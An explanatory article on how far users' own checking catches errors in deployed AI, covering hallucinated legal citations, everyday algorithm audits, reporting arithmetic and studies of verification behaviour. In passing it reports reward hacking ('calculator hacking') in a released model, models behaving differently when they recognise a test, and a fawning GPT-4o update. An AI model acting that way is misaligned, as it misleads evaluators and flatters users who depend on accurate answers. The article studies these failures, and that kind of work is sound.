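# Skeptical users as a check on deployed AI: what they catch and what they miss

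## Users as a check on AI: the idea and its background

People who use AI systems, or who receive their output from someone else, sometimes doubt what they read, check it and find that it is wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a filing in 2023 that cited judicial decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and reported that they could not find them. The judge penalized the two New York lawyers and their firm (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*).

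What share of AI errors do people like the airline's lawyers catch? The lawyers were reading the filing for their own purposes, not auditing ChatGPT, and they found the error when they tried to look something up. For much everyday AI output, an informal check like this is the last one before somebody acts on the answer.

### Why errors reach users at all

Developers test a model before they release it, but their test prompts cover only a tiny part of what people will go on to ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and behavior in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

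In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write that test suites may be too narrow and that testers pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, which makes those prompts a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Models also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it. To address these problems, the researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off before a reply, have the new model write that reply, and count the misbehavior. For types of misbehavior that later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

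It also greatly underestimated one problem in GPT-5.4, "calculator hacking", which is a form of reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route the developer did not intend). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2, about twenty times higher. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehavior if it occurred in roughly 0.003% of traffic, or 3 in 100,000, and could easily miss anything rarer.

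Three in 100,000 sounds negligible until one multiplies it out. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the obvious formula:

expected failures = Q × p

where Q is the number of requests and p the probability that any one of them fails. The paper offers it as a first approximation, since it leaves out users who adapt to the system or attack it. More than a billion people now use AI. If they sent only one request each per day, a fault at the 0.003% threshold would appear about 30,000 times a day. Hallucinations in particular have become less common, according to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report* that the newswire AAP carried, so p has fallen for that kind of error. But Q has grown, and the number of wrong answers that people actually receive depends on both.

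Developers know that errors get through, and they usually respond by putting a short notice near the chat box saying that the system can make mistakes and that users should verify anything important. This makes users responsible for checking without establishing that they can or will do it.

### Who does the catching

A *hallucination* is plausible AI output that is false or refers to something that does not exist. Its plausibility makes it hard to catch. One of the invented decisions in *Mata* had a docket number and a panel of real judges, though Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and it can happen even when the user tries to check. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT looked for the full text of that decision and couldn't find it, but he stood by it because it had not occurred to him that the program could invent a case.

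He was the *direct user*, the person who asked the AI for the output. A direct user sees an error first and can stop it before it spreads. The direct user also knows what the question was meant to ask, which people who receive the output later may not. But people often turn to an AI to save effort or because they don't know the answer, and both make it harder to catch a mistake. The lawyer in *Mata* had always practiced in state courts and was researching a point of federal bankruptcy law that was new to him.

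A *recipient* gets the output from someone else and has a stake in it. The airline's lawyers had strong reason to look for weaknesses in the filing and the training to find them, and they did not need to suspect ChatGPT to notice that a case was missing. A patient who gets an AI-written summary from a clinic also has a lot at stake but may have no way to tell whether it is right.

*Outside readers* are people who come across the output but have no stake in it, such as volunteers who examine published scientific papers. They act out of curiosity or a dislike of sloppy work. Someone who reads hundreds of papers this way can learn to spot signs that a single recipient would miss. But outside readers see only public material, after it is published, and they choose which of it to examine. They can't check a private conversation with a chatbot unless somebody posts it.

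### Everyday algorithm auditing

Academic work on the idea predates ChatGPT. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named a practice that had existed for years, in which ordinary users of a website or app "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" through day-to-day use. The paper uses "auditing" to mean testing whether a system works in a socially harmful way, for instance by treating people unequally by race, gender or class. The original subject was therefore bias, much more than factual error.

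They contrast this with formal audits, in which researchers, activists or a company's own staff design the test. Formal auditors may read the code, send a system automated queries, create fake accounts, or pay crowdworkers to try set tasks. Shen and colleagues argue that all of these methods miss problems that daily use exposes. Some faults appear only in social settings that a tester would not think to simulate, or when people use a product in ways its makers did not foresee. Auditors may also lack the background to see that an output is offensive or wrong. In the paper's best example, taken from earlier interviews with industry teams, one team had spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system, and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

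The paper collects 15 cases. In one, a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas". In another, an entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although her credit score was higher. In a third, an engineer saw Google Translate translate the Persian for "condolences" as "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people of certain countries, including Lebanon.

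The fullest case is Twitter's image cropping. In September 2020 a user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, to show a fault in the video program Zoom, and saw that Twitter's preview showed only him. He flipped the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Other users joined in, and one put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, so the testers swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the feature for bias before using it, and promised to rely less on the cropping model and give users more control.

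Shen and colleagues divide such episodes into four stages:

1. *Initiation*: someone runs into the fault, usually by accident.
2. *Awareness raising*: they tell others.
3. *Hypothesizing and testing*: users propose explanations and try them out.
4. *Remediation*: the company changes the system, or at least the press or the courts take notice.

An episode can stop at any stage or go back to an earlier one, and many never lead to a fix. In January 2019 a Twitter user pointed out that the same cropping algorithm had cut off the heads of the two women in a picture but not those of the two men. Hardly anyone pursued the issue, and the post had little effect.

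The paper also examines two other cases closely. From about 2011, small businesses on the review site Yelp accused it of hiding their good reviews when they declined to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, attracted a great deal of publicity and went to court, where they lost for lack of evidence. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that their overall score came out at 2.5 out of 10. This distortion was real and reproducible but got little publicity, although the site later lowered the minimum to 1. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp users had more to lose and could talk to each other, which the Booking.com users could not. If they are right, the amount of publicity a fault gets is weak evidence about whether it exists, and the faults people remember are a skewed sample of those users found.

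The paper also distinguishes faults that one example can show from faults that only a comparison can show. One photo labelled "gorillas" was enough to show a fault. A researcher who saw an advertisement about arrest records next to her own name had to search for many names before she could show that Black-sounding names drew more of these advertisements. One lookup can show that a court decision is made up, so in that respect hallucinations ought to be easier for users to catch than bias.

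Twitter users could repeat each other's tests because they were all probing the same cropping algorithm. Repeating tests is harder with a chatbot, whose answers vary from one request to the next and, increasingly, from one user to the next. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that once a system adapts to each person's history, some harms arise only during that person's conversations, and audits that start from a blank memory will not find them. This makes users' own observations more valuable but also harder for anyone else to confirm. Cha adds that the people who report harms often don't benefit from the fix.

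### What researchers learned by watching users look

The 2021 cases came from news stories and old discussion threads. Much of the same group studied users directly in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 23 people and had each of them think aloud while searching Google Images, first for subjects where the team expected biased results ("thug", "librarian", "wedding") and then for anything the participant wanted to try. For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of harmful algorithmic behavior they came across online. Some later met in small workshops to review each other's reports.

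The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. In the interviews, participants usually spotted the biases the team had expected and some it had missed, such as the absence of disabled people from wedding pictures. DeVos and colleagues describe a three-part process in which people get an idea of where to look, make sense of what they find, and think about what should change.

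What people noticed depended heavily on who they were. One participant, who mentioned being plus-size, saw that pictures of groups left out larger bodies, and also thought of searching for "gamer" because of talks with a partner about how male the video game world was. Participants also disagreed about the same results. One thought the pictures for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others complained that there was almost no diversity. A varied group of users will therefore probably find more faults than a uniform one, but even a varied group may miss a fault unrelated to any member's experience.

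Participants in the study also made mistakes. Some expected a bias, searched for it, and concluded that it was there on little or no evidence. Ten of the 23 said they had trouble telling whether a bias was present. Seven thought that search results should reflect reality and then assumed that they did; one saw mostly women in a set of pictures and inferred that the field must be mostly female. These seven showed overreliance even though the researchers had just asked them to look for errors. Only 77 of the 160 reports described the problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm. The study paid $5 per report, up to $30, which may have encouraged some thin reports, but the researchers expect noise in any scheme of this sort. They also note that no user would report harms that leave no visible trace, or harms to people who never use the system, such as families whose cases a child-welfare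 worker assesses with the help of software.

Researchers have since built tools to organize this kind of work, among them the one described in *WeAudit* (2025).

### The missing denominator

These cases don't show what share of faults users catch. Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases that at least one of them already knew, then searched news and social media for more, and they say the set is not comprehensive. Every case in such a collection is one that somebody noticed. A search cannot find an *escaped error*, which nobody recognizes before the output is relied on. Fifteen catches are therefore consistent with users catching nearly every fault or only one in a million.

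The diary study comes a little closer, because in the interviews the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with some of the results. But they had told participants to look for bias and had recruited people interested enough to sign up for a study of it. They also give no figure for how often participants found bias, only the word "typically".

Collecting far more catches does not solve the problem either. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5.7 million posts on the discussion site Reddit, from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept 575,000 about harm from AI. About 16% of these concerned hallucinations and other inaccuracies. Some described problems missing from a leading expert list of AI risks, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, which is decent support for the claim that users see things experts overlook.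 But Rowe and colleagues call the posts "partial, distributed and noisy traces", and the share kept, about a tenth, means little. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums where such posts were most common, Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the public, and 30% of the kept posts in a hand-checked sample did not belong.

Users post only about errors they notice, so their complaints alone can't show what share of errors they catch. To measure that share, someone has to find the errors in a body of AI output without relying on complaints, then count how many of them users had already found.

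## From an error to a correction: the steps and the arithmetic

For one user's doubt to correct an error for anyone else, the user has to come across a wrong output, check it, recognize the error and report it, and then someone with the power to correct it has to do so. The process can fail at any step. In *Mata*, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT checked its output but didn't recognize the error. The airline's lawyers recognized it, reported it and got it corrected, partly because they had a judge to report to. A person using a chatbot alone has nobody so obvious to tell.

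### Private and public catches

Three rates describe the steps before the correction. The *checking rate*, c, is the share of outputs that a person compares with something other than the output, such as a court database or a textbook. The *recognition rate*, d, is the share of wrong outputs that people identify as wrong when they check them. The *reporting rate*, r, is the share of recognized errors that people report to someone who can correct them for others.

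Multiplying c by d gives the chance that a person who meets an error catches it. This is a private catch, and it protects one person. Someone who notices that a chatbot has stated the wrong dose of a medicine can ask a pharmacist instead, but the next person to ask the chatbot may get the same wrong dose. Multiplying by r as well gives the chance of a public catch, which can protect other people.

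Suppose that c = 0.3, d = 0.4 and r = 0.01. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. If 1,000 people get the same wrong answer, 300 check it, 120 recognize the error and about one reports it. The other 880 don't find the error by checking.

Reporting has by far the most room to improve in this example. If everyone checked every answer and recognized every error, the chance of a public catch would rise about eightfold, from 0.0012 to 0.01. Raising the reporting rate from 1% to 10% would increase it slightly more, to 0.012. But better reporting would protect nobody until a correction arrived, whereas checking every answer and recognizing every error would protect all 1,000 people directly.

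Simple multiplication works only if people check wrong answers as often as right ones. They may check more when an answer looks odd, which would make the checking rate, c, higher for clumsy errors than for plausible hallucinations. The rate can also change over time, for instance if people relax as errors become rarer.

### One error, many encounters

A single person has little chance of making a public catch, but many people may meet the same error. Write q for c·d·r. Each person fails to report with probability 1 − q, so if n people act independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. Hence:

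chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.0012, an error that people meet 1,000 times has about a 70% chance of being reported, while an error met only once has a 0.12% chance. Informal checking is therefore much more likely to catch common errors than rare ones, even when the rare ones do more harm.

A report can also come late. On average, the first one arrives at about the 833rd encounter (1 divided by q), after about 730 people have failed to catch the error. A report then leads to a correction only if the developer acts on it. If the developer acted on only one report in five, the chance that 1,000 encounters led to a correction would be about 21%.

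Developers have a decent reason not to act on every report, because some are *false alarms*, meaning correct outputs that a person flags as wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and people who check answers also flag 2% of the correct ones they check. At the rates above, users would recognize 12 errors and raise about 59 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be right.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting individual reports and acting on patterns among them, because one bad experience may not indicate a general fault. It begins with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. So many users complained online about its fawning that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault appeared to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Dai and colleagues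 point out that a failure affecting few users might never attract that kind of attention.

Waiting for a pattern widens the gap between common and rare errors. If a developer investigates only after five matching reports, an error that people encounter 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance of reaching that number, compared with about 99% for an error they encounter 10,000 times.

### The claim that many eyes find every bug

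Programmers argued about this long before chatbots. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built in public, was so reliable with the claim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds.

Raymond's longer, more careful version covers "almost every problem" and requires a large base of co-developers as well as testers. He argued that each new person uses the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools, which makes it more likely that a given bug will be easy for somebody. He also noted that Linux contributors were not a random sample, because they had cared enough to use the software, learn how it worked and write a plausible fix. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is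 usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

Most chatbot users haven't passed such a filter, and they can't read the model's workings the way a programmer reads code. Raymond's evidence was also fairly loose. He reasoned that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, but working software can contain a serious bug without collapsing.

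Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used for encryption, let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory with each request. Developers added the faulty feature in December 2011, and the flaw became public only in April 2014, although anyone could have read the code in the meantime. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that the adage was valid, but that visible code is no help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. The project had one full-time developer. In the terms used here, n was very large and c was close to zero.

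Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, tested Raymond's claim on the Chromium web browser, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 security flaws that emerged after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a flaw, even after the researchers allowed for file size. The study found only an association, and extra reviewers probably don't create flaws. Difficult files may attract more reviewers. But files were less likely to contain a flaw if their reviewers had previously worked on security fixes, which suggests that reviewers' experience can matter more than their number.

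*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws, says the claim "tends to hold", though practice is often more complicated. Those outsiders look for flaws deliberately and expect payment, so they resemble auditors more than ordinary users.

### Why more users help less than the formula suggests

The 70% figure depends on every error having the same q. Suppose instead that half of all errors are ones nobody can recognize, perhaps because the sources people check contain the same mistake, and that the other half have q = 0.0024. The average q is still 0.0012, but the chance of a report after 1,000 encounters falls to about 45%, and it never rises above 50% however many people encounter the error.

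| Times people meet the error | Chance of a report if every error has q = 0.0012 | Chance if half have q = 0.0024 and half have q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 11% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 45% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Proofreaders face the same problem. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) criticized a model in which a reader has a fixed chance p of spotting any misprint, so that a share (1 − p)^k remains after k readings. If p is 90%, four readings leave one misprint in 10,000. But some misprints are harder to spot than others (a slip in a long German title is harder than "hte"), and the early readings remove the easy ones, leaving the hard ones. In a case Tierney thought quite plausible, where the chance of spotting a misprint still averaged 90%, four readings left 22 times as many misprints as the model predicted.

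Variation between people does not cause this problem. If one user in 100 is a specialist who reports far more than the rest, and errors reach users at random, using the average q still gives the right answer. So Raymond's case for a varied crowd holds up well. The problem arises when an error is hard for everyone to spot, or when it reaches only the people least able to spot it. Medical errors in answers to patients, for example, may never reach a doctor.

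Personalized output of the kind Cha described also weakens the formula. If 1,000 people each receive a different wrong answer, they will still send about 1.2 reports between them, but each report will concern a different error, so n is 1 for each error. A report then helps other people only if the developer can work out what kind of fault caused the error and correct all faults of that kind.

#### Leaving it to others

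The formula is also wrong if people check less because they expect others to do it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what selfish but rational people would do when a system's reliability depends on everyone's effort. In the simplest version each of n people gains 1 if the system works and pays 1 for each unit of effort. The probability P that it works rises with total effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A person keeps adding effort only while the next unit raises P by enough to repay its cost, so they all stop where

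P′(total effort) = 1

where P′ is the gain in P from one more unit. The number of people does not appear in this condition. A thousand identical people therefore put in the same total effort as one person would alone. The best total for the group is where n·P′ = 1, and it goes up as the group grows. When people differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies the case where one volunteer is enough to help everybody. Suppose that in a group of n people, anyone who sends a report loses k, and a report from anyone is worth b to each person, including the sender. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, people gain as much from waiting as from reporting, so the chance that none of the other n − 1 people reports must equal k/b. The chance that nobody at all reports is then (k/b)^(n/(n−1)). If k is a tenth of b,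 this is 1% for two people, about 8% for ten and almost 10% for a thousand. *Let George Do It* states the general result that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. The opposite would be true if each person's chance of reporting didn't depend on the size of the group. In experiments, people tend to volunteer less in larger groups, but the predicted increase in cases where nobody volunteers has not generally appeared.

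Free-riding should affect reporting more than private checking, since a person who checks an answer before using it gets most of the benefit. Free-riding also requires people to believe that others have seen the same text. Readers of a published paper know that others have seen it and may reasonably assume that a reviewer has already looked up the references, while a chatbot user often has no idea whether anyone else has seen the same answer.

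### Floor counts and random audits

The expected number of reports is E × q, where E is the number of times people meet a wrong output and q is the chance that each encounter leads to a report. Twelve reports could come from 10,000 encounters at q = 0.0012 or from 1,000 encounters at q = 0.012. If errors halve while twice as many people check, the expected number of reports stays the same.

A tally of caught errors gives only a minimum for the true number (a *floor count*), and even that is sound only if someone has removed the false alarms and duplicates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), warns that its counts reflect who publishes and do not estimate how often agents fail. It also records a whole malware campaign as one entry, however many victims there were. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which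 compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those about large, English-speaking organizations.

A random audit is the most direct way to find out what users missed. An auditor draws outputs at random, has competent people check every one, and looks up which errors users had already flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sampled answers are wrong and users had flagged six of the 50. The error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, and users caught about 12% of the errors. Because 50 errors is a small sample, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

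An auditor must check about 100,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a fault that occurs in 3 of every 100,000. That rate is the threshold in OpenAI's simulation study.

Auditors also miss errors, and they disagree about what counts as one. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same AI-written summaries. One marked 176 and the other 154, but they agreed on only about a third, even when any overlap between the marked passages counted as agreement. Either person auditing alone would have missed many errors or listed many that the other did not consider errors.

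If researchers know how reliable a detector is, they can correct for its mistakes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) does this for a program that flags hallucinated text in 30 languages:

estimated error rate = (precision × number flagged) / (recall × total output)

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. The same formula works for people. In the earlier example, users flagged about 71 of 10,000 answers, one flag in six was right, and users caught 12% of the errors. Using these figures, the formula gives the true error rate of 1%. But precision and recall must be measured on material where somebody already knows the right answers, and they may differ in everyday use.

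Hallucinations can also be estimated without judging each case. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts scientific citations that match no known work, treats their frequency before language models as the normal rate of bibliographic error, and attributes the later excess to hallucination. This method does not rely on complaints, but it would overestimate hallucinations if anything else made citations harder to match over the same years.

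### Capture–recapture

Two incomplete lists of errors can sometimes reveal how many are on neither. Biologists use the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. In proofreading, the two catches are the errors that two readers find. If n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of errors on both, the estimated total is

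N = n1 × n2 / m

For lists of 200 and 150 errors with 30 in common, N is 1,000. The second reader found 30 of the first reader's 200 errors, or 15%. If that reader also found 15% of all errors, the 150 errors on the second list are 15% of the total, which is therefore 1,000. Together the two readers found 320 different errors, so both missed an estimated 680.

Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* gives the derivation. If there are M errors and two readers find each one with probabilities p1 and p2, they should find about p1·M and p2·M errors. If they work independently, both should find about p1·p2·M of the same errors. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives an estimate of M without requiring p1 or p2 to be known. The mathematician George Pólya made the proofreading version famous in the 1970s (Klazar 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*), but demographers had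 used the estimate for births and deaths decades earlier.

Software engineers took up capture-recapture in the 1970s. One early version used bugs planted by the researchers, and another compared the bug lists of two testers. From 1992 they applied the method to inspections, in which several people separately read a design document before anyone writes the code. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the work that followed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Bucholz and Laplante (2009), in *A dynamic capture–recapture model for software defect prediction*, adapted the method to the defect reports that users send in after release. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats successive batches of reports from crowdsourced testers as successive catches.

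*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the estimates on documents whose defects the researchers already knew. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected these documents individually, and the researchers combined their lists to simulate every possible team of a given size. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough; with three, one of the better versions was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%.

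The simple formula makes no allowance for errors that neither reader can recognize. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, but neither reader can recognize 500 of them. If the readers independently list 200 and 150 of the other 500, their lists will have about 60 errors in common, and the formula will estimate a total of 500. Errors that users cannot recognize are therefore missing from both their reports and the estimate of what they missed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet.

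Lists that depend on each other cause the same mistake. If the second reader has seen the first list, or both have followed the same newspaper, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. This is a serious obstacle to using public collections of AI errors. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that most contributors to the AI Incident Database read about an incident in an article and then submit it. Dai and colleagues note that the OECD's incident monitor gathers news headlines. An incident that no journalist covered will probably be on neither list.

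Estimates can also be too high. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread one and record a "ghost" animal that they never catch again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ghosts lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. False alarms can have the same effect, as can two users describing the same chatbot error in different words. A model update between the two lists can too, because the second group of users then encounters partly different errors.

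These mistakes may not show up in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions had gone unrecorded, then compared the estimates with the true totals. Some estimates were badly wrong, with nothing in the output to show it. Before trusting such an estimate, a researcher has to find out how people compiled the lists, because it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether one list influenced the other.

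## Who checks AI answers, how often and why

Most people say they check AI answers at least some of the time. Records of people's behavior show much less checking, though some checking goes unrecorded.

### What people say

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, used an open question to ask whether people check AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said "always", while another 28% said little more than yes.

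Much of this doesn't count toward the checking rate as defined earlier, which requires comparing an output with something else. Some people meant that they reread the text for grammar or tone. Only 25% described looking at another source, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

A security company's survey sounds gloomier. For F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), researchers questioned 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026, about 1,100 of them chatbot users. Among the users, 29.9% said they check answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. F-Secure sells protection against online risks and so gains if people worry about chatbots. (Google, for its part, gains if people believe that users check.)

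The two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Kelley and colleagues counted "sometimes" as checking and got 75%. F-Secure grouped "sometimes" with "rarely" and "never", and reported that 70.1% of respondents gave one of those three answers. If F-Secure had counted "sometimes" as checking, its figure would have been 64.5%.

Wording probably explains some of the remaining gap. Someone answering an open question can say "yes" without saying how often, whereas F-Secure reported its answers on a frequency scale. F-Secure's summary also describes the 35.5% as people who rarely or never check responses "that sound confident", and people may well check those less often than other responses. The surveys also covered different countries, and habits may have changed in the 11 months between them.

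Neither survey measures the share of AI answers that get checked, because both count people rather than answers. Someone who says they check "sometimes" could be checking every second answer or one in fifty. If regular checkers in F-Secure's survey check 75% of answers, occasional checkers 25% and everyone else 5%, the average is 33%. If they check 50%, 10% and 1% instead, the average is 19%.

Even these guesses may be too high, because heavy users account for most of the outputs and seem less careful. In F-Secure's survey, 44.1% of weekly chatbot users said they don't question a response further if it sounds right, compared with 58.1% of people who use chatbots several times a day.

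### What people do

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 11 kinds of user behavior in 9,830 anonymized conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. A Claude model searched the conversations for these behaviors. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%.

Users questioned Claude's facts and reasoning less often when it produced something like a document, a piece of code or an app. They checked facts in 5.5% of those conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, and questioned the reasoning in 13%, compared with 16.2%. Yet they gave Claude more instructions, such as what format to use. Anthropic suggests that users may check less because a polished product looks finished, or because accuracy matters less in tasks such as designing a screen layout.

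Its third explanation is that users checked answers outside the conversation, where Anthropic can't see them run code, search the web or show a draft to a colleague. This is a serious gap, particularly for code, since running it is the obvious test. The share of conversations in which somebody checked something is therefore probably well above 8.7%.

But the true checking rate could also be lower. A conversation counts even if the user checks only one claim out of dozens, and Anthropic left out brief exchanges, where people may be even less critical. Within the sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they built on its first response, but in only 3.2% of those where they didn't.

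Checking is easier to track in web searches. Google often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its results, and anyone can check it by clicking the links to its sources. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that six in ten US adults say they read AI summaries in search results.

Few users seem to open the links cited in AI answers. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 consenting US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source it cited in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% for pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with an AI Overview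 (26% against 16%).

The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but could still partly reflect the kind of question Google chooses to summarize. The researchers reconstructed the results pages in April, so some people may have seen slightly different pages.

A newer experiment deals with both problems. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in January 2026 and gave them a browser extension that, for a random group, removed the summaries without leaving a visible gap. When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The summaries cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. When a search didn't trigger a summary, the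 two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. In a later ProMarket article, the researchers reported slightly larger effects: a 39.8% drop in clicks and a 34.5% relative increase in searches with no outside click.

People have to open a page to get an answer when there is no summary, but clicking is optional when there is one, and some people already know enough to judge what they read. The 38% figure therefore doesn't measure how much checking fell. Still, someone who opens none of the sources has not compared the summary with them, and such comparisons would reveal a fair number of problems. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) broke a large set of summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Some of those claims may be true, but a reader who relied on the citation would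 be mistaken about where the claim came from.

### An experiment that tracked checking

None of these records shows whether people check the answers that most need it. To find out, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and watch what people do with them, as Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did in *The Decision to Verify*.

The study's 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three for each person, and the researchers randomly varied which ones. On the question of which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror, the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants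 could click a button on each page to search Google for the question, or use any other source they liked, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most participants either checked every time or not at all. Eighty-two opened an ordinary web page (not another chatbot or an AI summary) for every one of the six questions. Sixty-three never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions but not others.

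Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, but people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary web page. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought with them, but they measured it after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

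Participants' accounts of their checking didn't match the log very well. Asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, about twice the number whose web visits varied from question to question. Perhaps some found that their condition was met every time. Most participants mentioned intuition, such as a sense that an answer sounded wrong, but people looked up right answers as often as wrong ones, so their intuition wasn't helping them choose which answers to check.

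The researchers also examined what went with choosing the correct option:

| Participant or behavior | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted chatbots more | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Thought the question hard for a chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Felt more familiar with the topic | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Knew more AI terms | No clear difference | More accurate |
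| Opened more ordinary web pages | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Opened more AI pages | More accurate | No clear difference |

When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic tended to be less accurate. This is a little worrying because many people rely on their own knowledge to decide whether an answer needs checking.

Ordinary web searching made no clear difference in either case. This result probably depends on the questions asked. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which published sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who searched could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. Searching should work much better against invented court cases like those in *Mata*. People can also accept an error that is right in front of them, as in experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave.

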